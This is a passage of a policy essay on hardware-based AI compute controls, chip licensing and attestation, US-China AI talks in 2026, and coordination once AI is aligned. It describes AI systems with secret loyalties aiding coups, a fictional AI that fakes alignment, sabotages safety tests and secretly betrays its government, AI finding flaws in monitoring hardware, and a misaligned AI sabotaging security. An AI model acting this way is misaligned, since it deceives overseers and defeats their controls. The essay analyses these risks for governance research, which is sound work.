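Supporters acknowledge that these systems could be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie write that a worldwide system for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse in many ways". They worry mainly that the governments in charge could use it to advance their own interests instead of security. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could "compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralize information and power".

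A civil-liberties campaigner would probably go further and warn that a government could use chip licences against its critics. If every data-centre chip in the country had to renew its licence each month, the government could withhold renewal from a newspaper that ran its own AI system and had published something embarrassing, then blame a technical fault. It could do the same to an opposition party. A government can already raid a building or cut off the electricity, but people would notice and a court might intervene. Withholding a licence is less noticeable, and it also works on chips in other countries, which the government's police can't reach.

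Hardware controls could also concentrate power in the states that run them. If those governments exempted their own military projects, they could keep developing more powerful AI while everyone else's chips blocked such work. Their rivals could catch up only by making new chips or defeating the devices. The result would resemble one state secretly evading the rules, except that the exemption would be official.

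Aarne and Petrie reply that governments are unlikely to build such a system unless they believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they will want some form of control anyway. The United States already monitors chip exports, and flexHEGs could make oversight more private, make its rules more transparent and reduce its dependence on one country. This is a good argument if the alternative is cruder control. But the hardware would remain after the emergency and make control easier for a later government with worse reasons.

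### Would the safeguards work?

One safeguard is to require the consent of several states. If five states can sign operating licences, the number of signatures each chip needs determines who can shut it down.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Five | Each state can keep its own chips running, even if it is cheating |
| Three of five | Three | Any three states can shut down the chips of the other two |
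| Five of five | One | Any state can shut down everyone's chips |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence could need only one state's signature, so anyone's chips would stop only if all five states refused to sign. This is the safest option against abuse, but the states could not use it to punish a member that broke the agreement, because that member would sign its own licences. It would mainly stop smugglers and others whom no member wanted to protect.

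Consent between states also does little to protect people from their own government. Another member could in theory license the newspaper's chips, but the newspaper's own government could still send the police. All five governments might also be willing to restrict something that threatened them all, such as software that helps dissidents avoid surveillance. Aarne and Petrie would confine the system to genuine threats to international security and write protections into national laws or even constitutions. Those protections would help most where courts can overrule the government.

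Another safeguard is a minimum amount of computing that the devices would always allow. Small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything. The authorities could also irrevocably permit particular work, such as running models they had confirmed to be safe.

The value of this guarantee depends on how large the permitted clusters are. Suppose the limit were 16 H100s, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which is a word or part of a word. At a tenth of their full speed, the chips would produce

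16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 8,000 tokens per second.

This is enough for 160 people at a time if each receives 50 tokens per second. The model and the speed are round figures for illustration. A newspaper or a university department could continue its work, but a company with millions of customers could not.

The guarantee also has to survive later updates. It offers no protection against the approving states if they can agree to sign an update that removes it. Aarne and Petrie would like each ruleset to be able to limit later ones, but say this may not be technically feasible. Manufacturers could instead build the minimum permanently into the hardware, but then nobody could reduce it if small clusters became dangerous. If algorithms improved threefold each year, 16 chips would be as useful after three years as 432 are today.

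The third safeguard is to exempt consumer devices. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on phones or other personal communication devices. They think governments could probably also exempt gaming chips, although the best of these are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice if a state or large company gathered enough gaming chips to build a powerful cluster. Officials could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their chips had gone to ordinary buyers.

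This protects what people compute at home, but it does little for people who use AI through a company's data centre, because an authority could restrict the chips there.

Governments would also face pressure to reconsider the exemption if someone used gaming chips for a serious attack. Aarne and Petrie argue that controls on new consumer chips would achieve little even then, because governments could not practically recall the old ones. Governments would instead rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, to stop dangerous users. That could mean more surveillance, though people's computers would remain free of controls.

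They also mention a small tax on general-purpose features or fast networking, which would encourage manufacturers to make consumer AI chips more like those in games consoles, which are hard to use for arbitrary software. The tax might make misuse harder, but it would also remove some of the freedom the exemption was meant to protect.

Each of these safeguards offers some protection, but all are weakest when the governments involved agree with each other. Leaving out the off-switch would be a simpler protection, though states would then have to respond to breaches by other means, such as sanctions or ending the agreement.

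### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to such a system, agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

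The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on when an incident was serious enough to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

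In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader aims. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Sharing test methods would be useful, but it would not show either government whether the other had applied them to a particular model.

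Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a less specific account, in which Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement, but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's supports this.

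These reports mention no inspections, monitored chips or other means of verification. The military promise would be particularly hard to check, because a chip could record that someone pressed a button to approve an attack but could not easily show that the person had considered the decision properly.

A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met for their summit, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed the rule. It would be hard to start a joint chip-design project while such disputes continue.

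The incident channel could nevertheless give both governments a reason to want better evidence. One expert VOA interviewed gave the example of an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. If the system were American and the hospital Chinese, the US government would badly want China to believe it was an accident. A signed record from hardware that both countries trusted might help persuade China, but at present the US could offer only its own account.

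## What would be left to coordinate once advanced systems are aligned

Most proposals for limiting AI are motivated by the danger that people will lose control of it. Scher and colleagues, for example, want to halt dangerous development only until it can proceed without the risks they describe. If every leading developer could make its systems reliably do what it intends, a long halt would lose its main justification. But governments would still have rivals with very capable systems that obeyed those rivals.

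### What alignment would and would not solve

Alignment would remove the danger that a system pursues aims nobody gave it. It would also make safety tests more informative, because developers would no longer have to worry that a model behaves well only while they watch.

Alignment would not stop people from misusing AI. A developer can train its model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but someone who steals the model can retrain it to obey. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the members of an agreement could restrict what they supply to outsiders, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with weapons technology. Monitoring chips would discourage buyers from reselling them illegally, but it would do little about terrorists who already had chips, since terrorists are the least likely to give in to sanctions. Sellers would have to vet their customers beforehand, which the hardware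 cannot help with.

Some developers might also skip the safety work even if everyone knew how to do it. Scher and Thiergart discuss safety cases, which are a developer's detailed arguments that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might depart from its own safety case because the monitoring is expensive, or because the case covers only some uses. For example, a company with a system approved only for AI research would not be allowed to use it to run a pharmaceutical business, however profitable that would be.

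Solving alignment would probably make this problem easier to police. Aarne and Petrie note that if researchers found particular design choices that made systems safe, the devices could require them. Chips are a poor tool for judging whether an unfamiliar model is dangerous, but they might well be able to confirm that a developer had followed those design choices.

Arms races, however, could become harder to prevent. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, each wants to go slowly if the other does because of the risk of extinction. If alignment cut that risk to zero, a country that wanted to win would do better by racing whatever its rival did, as in an ordinary arms race. Alignment would therefore make an agreement less urgent but harder to keep. An agreement would still be possible, since in Aarne and Petrie's model two equal states can prefer one even with no risk of catastrophe, if they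 detect breaches quickly and don't value victory too highly. A race between aligned systems could still end in war.

Alignment could even help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs cooperation from soldiers and officials, who might refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few officials could keep the best systems for weapons development, hacking and persuasion to themselves. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and thinks such a coup could happen in established democracies.

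Davidson and colleagues propose mostly institutional remedies. They say AI companies should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Attestation could help a little by showing auditors that a military computer was running the version of a model they had examined, though it could not show that this version had no secret loyalty.

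A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* noted that a successful coup would suggest that alignment was working, because the AI would have taken power and handed it to the person who asked. But the commenter also thought the plotters would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over, since they would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check. So if alignment were good but imperfect, an attempted coup could bring back the danger of losing control of AI.

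Alignment also does not make a government keep its word. Even if each government knew that its rival's systems obeyed orders, it would not know what those orders were.

### Guarantees about the balance of power

A state with better AI can use it to develop still better AI, so a small lead may grow. Suppose two states start level, but one state's AI becomes three times as capable each year and the other's only twice as capable. After five years the first state is ahead by a factor of

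(3 ÷ 2)⁵ ≈ 7.6.

A government that expected to fall behind like this might attack while it could still win. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger would remain even if an agreement completely solved loss of control.

They describe two kinds of promise that might reduce it. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any one state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee lets a state get ahead, but commits it not to use its lead to threaten the others' independence.

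Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to keep the balance:

| Guarantee | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on model size, training data or FLOP | Secure measurement on the chips, or close inspection | Algorithms keep improving |
| Cap on total data-centre compute | Reliable chip counts | Better algorithms get more from the same chips |
| Cap on what models can do | Tests that a developer cannot cheat | Nobody has such tests, and the state with more chips can still run more copies |
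| Shared access to leading models | Diplomatic pressure, plus special hardware if the supplier wants to protect the model | The leader can delay or refuse |
| Mutual veto | Chips that need licences from both sides | Either side could disable the other's chips |
| One joint international project | Chip monitoring to find rival projects outside it | Very hard to agree on politically |
| Limits on the size of armed forces | Ordinary arms inspections | AI may bring military advantages without new weapons |

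A cap on training runs would leave a country with more chips with an important advantage. If two states both obey a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, but one owns 10 million chips and the other 2 million, the first can run five times as many AI researchers and set them all to finding better algorithms. A cap on total compute would address this directly, so it may be more useful than a cap on training runs, and it needs no special hardware. But it would restrict all users, including hospitals and businesses.

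The mutual veto is the most drastic option. In its simplest form, it would let each bloc switch off much of the other's compute by refusing to renew licences. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely do this, and that a state falling behind would instead use the threat to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare the idea to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, under which states would deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

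Carlsmith thinks deterrence by sabotage looks dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to defend themselves. A licence veto would be less violent but have a similar weakness, since one state might secretly get around the licences. Governments also seem very unlikely to accept a foreign veto over chips that their armed forces rely on.

A more limited veto would apply only to new kinds of training run, or to running existing models on a much larger scale. Governments might find this easier to accept, but the device would have to detect what was new about a run, which is much harder than checking a licence.

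Guarantees need not apply equally to both sides. In one of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and to avoid it the United States lets China check that American development is moving slowly, and perhaps also shares some older models or part of the economic gains. Most of the monitoring would then take place in the United States, where the Chip Security Act does not require any.

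### Guarantees of sovereignty

Any balance-of-power guarantee requires the leading state to give up a large part of its advantage. The leader would much rather keep that advantage and promise not to use it to threaten anyone.

A state could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. For weapons that people can foresee, such as advanced missile defences, an ordinary treaty might be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972, although the United States left it 30 years later. The greater difficulty is that AI might invent a defence, or a way to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, that nobody had thought to ban. Inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research effort to rule this out. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on monitored chips do most of the research,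 but it would still be extremely intrusive.

Governments could make a broader promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would also protect countries without a nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone controlled by a language model that can distinguish attack from defence. Its owner could prove that the model had learned to refuse to attack. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. They also warn that a government might define a strike on missile launchers inside enemy territory as defensive, and its drones could then carry out the strike without breaking the promise.

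If the weaker state accepts a promise about known technologies and lets the leader continue, it may have little influence left by the time an unforeseen weapon appears. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while their armies and economies still give them influence. The leader would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, which is much harder to prove.

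In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the same problem from the leader's side. She argues that if the US government took over the development of advanced AI, it should plan from the start how to use a decisive lead without using violence, taking away its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She accepts that this may prove impossible, and argues that the government should then put diplomacy ahead of winning.

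### Checking military AI

Military AI would be easiest to monitor at fixed sites with narrow rules. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biological laboratory that needs powerful chips to analyse dangerous data. A flexHEG device might confirm that the laboratory was not training AI models on the data, without revealing its research. This would work only if other security measures kept the data inside the building. A similar device in a DNA synthesis machine could block it from making sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens.

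Weapons are harder to check. A state might want to prove that its drones cannot fire without human approval, or that a civilian drone is not a weapon at all. The device would have to be built into the drone so thoroughly that its owner could not replace it with an ordinary chip when a war began. The other side would also need to confirm this without learning much about how the drone worked. Aarne and Petrie leave both problems unsolved.

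If the device only produced evidence, the owner could stop providing it at any time. Aarne and Petrie think the threat of a response in kind could still sustain such an arrangement, which seems reasonable in peacetime. But in the first hours of a crisis, when accidental escalation is most likely, each government would have the most reason to hide what its drones were doing.

The devices could also be useful within a single country. As Aarne and Petrie note, whoever controlled the AI systems of a largely automated army would in effect control the country. Proof that military systems accepted orders only through the lawful chain of command would make a coup harder. Providing this proof should be easier than reassuring a foreign rival, because a country's own auditors could take the whole weapon apart.

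### An example: capping military compute

Suppose two states, A and B, both have aligned systems and agree to use no more than 10% of their AI chips for military work. B declares 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 480,000 are at military sites. (All the figures are invented.)

A starts by counting B's chips. Factory and customs records suggest that B should have 5.1 million, which would allow it 510,000 for military use. Its declared military sites hold 480,000, within the limit, but another 100,000 chips are missing. If those were all doing military work, B would have 580,000 military chips and would have broken the agreement. A cannot tell from the count whether the missing chips are in a secret bunker, have worn out or were smuggled abroad, or what B's 4.52 million civilian chips are doing.

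Attestation, in which chips sign statements about which models they run, can help with the civilian chips. If these statements account for 96% of the chips' capacity, the other 4% is equivalent to about 181,000 chips, six times the 30,000 that B has left in its allowance. So even coverage this high does not prove that B is keeping the agreement.

The 96% is not entirely reassuring either, because the statements identify the models but not the purpose of the work. An aligned general-purpose model could plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and the chip would perform much the same calculations in both cases.

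Inspectors would have a better chance of discovering what the chips were for. With the kind of access that AI Frontiers proposes for AI companies, they could read a cloud provider's contracts and question its staff. They might notice that a shipping company renting 60,000 chips owned no ships and had an office at a naval base. Those chips would raise the total from the declared 480,000 to 540,000, a breach of the limit that neither the count nor the attestations would have revealed.

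B would be unlikely to give inspectors the same access to its military sites. The inspectors could count the chips there, check the outside connections and measure the power supply. This would confirm how many chips the armed forces had, but not whether they were using them to plan troop movements or design a new missile defence.

*Article VII* of a draft treaty on superintelligence lists possible ways to monitor declared clusters, including inspectors, on-chip mechanisms, sealed cameras, and rerunning declared work at an international agency's own facility. Rerunning might suit civilian data centres but not military ones, because no military would send its war plans to an international agency.

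The negotiators could make their rule easier to check by writing it so that it doesn't depend on what the chips are used for. For instance, the rule might allow the armed forces to use only the chips at declared sites, and ban any connection between those sites and other data centres. A could then verify most of the agreement by counting chips and inspecting cables, though it would still need inspectors or spies to find front companies.

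A more serious problem with the cap is that, in a crisis, B could switch all its civilian chips to military work within hours and increase its military compute about tenfold. It would not need to train new models, since aligned general-purpose systems would follow new orders. A would probably notice and do the same. The agreement would therefore limit how much compute the two armies used in peacetime, but not how much they could use in a war. A cap on total compute would limit both, but it would burden civilians much more.

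### The case for letting the limits go

Limiting AI delays its benefits, and the delay is harder to justify once systems are aligned. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that even a perfectly run slowdown would generally benefit people alive today only if it lasted perhaps a few years at most. This could be true even if the initial risk from AI was 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast it reduces the risk. When systems are aligned, waiting does not reduce the risk of losing control, so a limit is justified only if it prevents some other disaster.

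War is the obvious candidate, but a general limit would have to prevent a great deal of it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would save as many lives as it cost only if it lowered the chance of a war that killed a billion people by

60 million ÷ 1 billion = 6 percentage points.

That is a lot to expect from one year. But the assumption that AI would end death is extreme. If AI prevented only a tenth of these deaths, 0.6 points would be enough. The calculation also ignores future generations, who would lose far more from a war that destroyed civilisation.

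The objection is strongest against limits on all computing power. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, or a device that only reports what a military laboratory is doing, would delay very few medical discoveries.

Many supporters of a slowdown have reasons besides alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's Plan A is also meant to give governments more time to deal with concentrated power and massive job losses. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo defended roughly a decade of slower development partly because it would allow time to settle questions of distribution. These are real problems, but a country could do much about unemployment through taxes and welfare without asking its rivals to limit their chips.

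Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) argues that governments should be ready to slow AI research, but acknowledges that the benefits of doing so might not outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly. It therefore calls for any intervention to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. By that standard, a lasting cap on all compute would be hard to defend once advanced systems are aligned.

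Lasting controls could also entrench whoever was powerful when they began. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Human institutions change partly because the people in them die, disagree or disobey, and aligned AI systems might do none of these things.

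A balance-of-power guarantee is especially open to this criticism because its purpose is to preserve an existing balance. If the United States and China each reserved 40% of the world's compute, everyone else would share the remaining 20%. India, which has more people than either, would have good reason to object. If the chips enforced the shares and every change needed American and Chinese signatures, India might never be able to change them.

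But a race could entrench power even more narrowly. If one government won and its AI systems obeyed only that government, nobody else could veto its decisions. An agreement between several states is probably safer, provided they can leave or revise it. The need for that flexibility is a reason to prefer devices that only produce evidence and agreements that expire unless renewed.

### Aligned systems as negotiators and inspectors

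Aligned AI might make many of these hardware mechanisms unnecessary by negotiating better agreements and checking compliance itself. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published before Plan A, shows both the appeal of this idea and how it could go wrong.

In the scenario, the United States and China both have superhuman AI by mid-2028. The American system is aligned, but the Chinese one only pretends to be. American diplomats offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. China runs them with the help of older models and finds nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that the Chinese system may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been managing the data centres' security. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick, and the two sides fail to agree. Lie detectors don't help either, because China would not trust American ones and its own AI might have tampered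 with Chinese ones.

The two AI systems then make a secret deal, along with a public peace treaty that both governments like. They agree to design a new AI called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, and new chips that can run nothing else. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every hidden chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win something like a civil war against its own machines.

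This answer to the problem of hidden chips is clever but fictional. Its conclusion should worry anyone who fears lock-in, because no later order or retraining can override the new AI's main purpose. The Chinese government also agrees without knowing that its negotiator has betrayed it.

If both systems were aligned, neither would betray its government in this way, and each would bargain for its own side. They might reach compromises faster than human negotiators and find some that humans would miss. But they could not make either government believe the other's promises, because an AI inspector loyal to one side has the same credibility problem as a human one.

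Alternatively, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI could evaluate each country's models and report only whether they met the agreed standard. Unlike a human inspector, the AI could be given full access and then erased. They say this depends on favourable developments in AI. The two sides would have to agree on how to train the inspector, then confirm that the computer was really running it. That confirmation would require secure attestation, so they would still need trustworthy hardware.

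Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time with a few years of research, but might be as hard as alignment itself for later systems. If alignment were solved, the technical obstacle would largely disappear. A government could then design its systems to obey the treaty even when ordered to break it. The other side would still want proof that the government had done so and had no other systems without this constraint.

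### Would highly capable AI defeat the hardware?

Engineers designed most of today's proposals with human attackers in mind. In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart consider what would happen if AI systems could do the work of expert humans. They start from Nevo and colleagues' description of the most dangerous operation a data centre might face, which is comparable to 1,000 people spending years and up to $1 billion on one target. They suggest that with expert-level AI, a state's most important operations might look more like 100,000 AI systems that match or exceed human experts.

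If 1,000 people needed three years to find a flaw in a guarantee processor, 100,000 AI systems working at human speed could do the same amount of work in about 11 days. The search would probably take longer than that, because the work would not divide so neatly and opening chips in a laboratory takes time however many researchers are available. But old chips could remain important for three or four years, so an attacker would have plenty of time to exploit any flaw that a firmware update could not fix.

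Defenders could use AI too. Scher and Thiergart expect automated researchers to improve some verification methods, such as testing what a model can do, and defenders can update those methods as attackers get better. They are more worried about mechanisms built into chips, which are slow to replace. They also mention that new technology might break the cryptography that signed statements depend on, and that superintelligent systems might find ways to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors monitor. Chip counts, which otherwise need the least new technology, would then not include those chips.

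A misaligned AI that helped secure the system might sabotage it. Alignment would remove this danger, but one side could still order its aligned AI to plant a weakness, so each side would want its own AI systems to examine every design. These competing reviewers would probably find more flaws than today's engineers do, though each side might keep the most useful ones secret.

The hardware may not be ready in time. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast made as of early 2026, estimates that fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037 if chip companies cooperated and had plenty of money. A simpler version, with added devices that show signs of tampering and occasional inspections, might be ready between 2029 and 2033. According to the forecast, highly dangerous AI could arrive before the full version, although AI might also speed up the engineering. It describes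 the flexHEG work as stalled, with no active projects.

If capable AI can find flaws in these mechanisms within weeks, devices that engineers can inspect and replace are preferable to permanent features of the chip. Inspectors will have to visit more often, and the parties will need a way to replace a compromised device without abandoning the agreement. A ruleset meant to last for decades would be the riskiest choice, since one undiscovered flaw could free one side while the other remained bound.

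Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligence. Yet in another of their scenarios, a company solves alignment in the 2030s and asks its superhuman AI to set up a worldwide monitoring system, because other developers could still build misaligned systems. The AI has much better ideas than today's researchers, but it still needs time to develop the technology, and it needs the agreement of governments that may not trust the company that built it.
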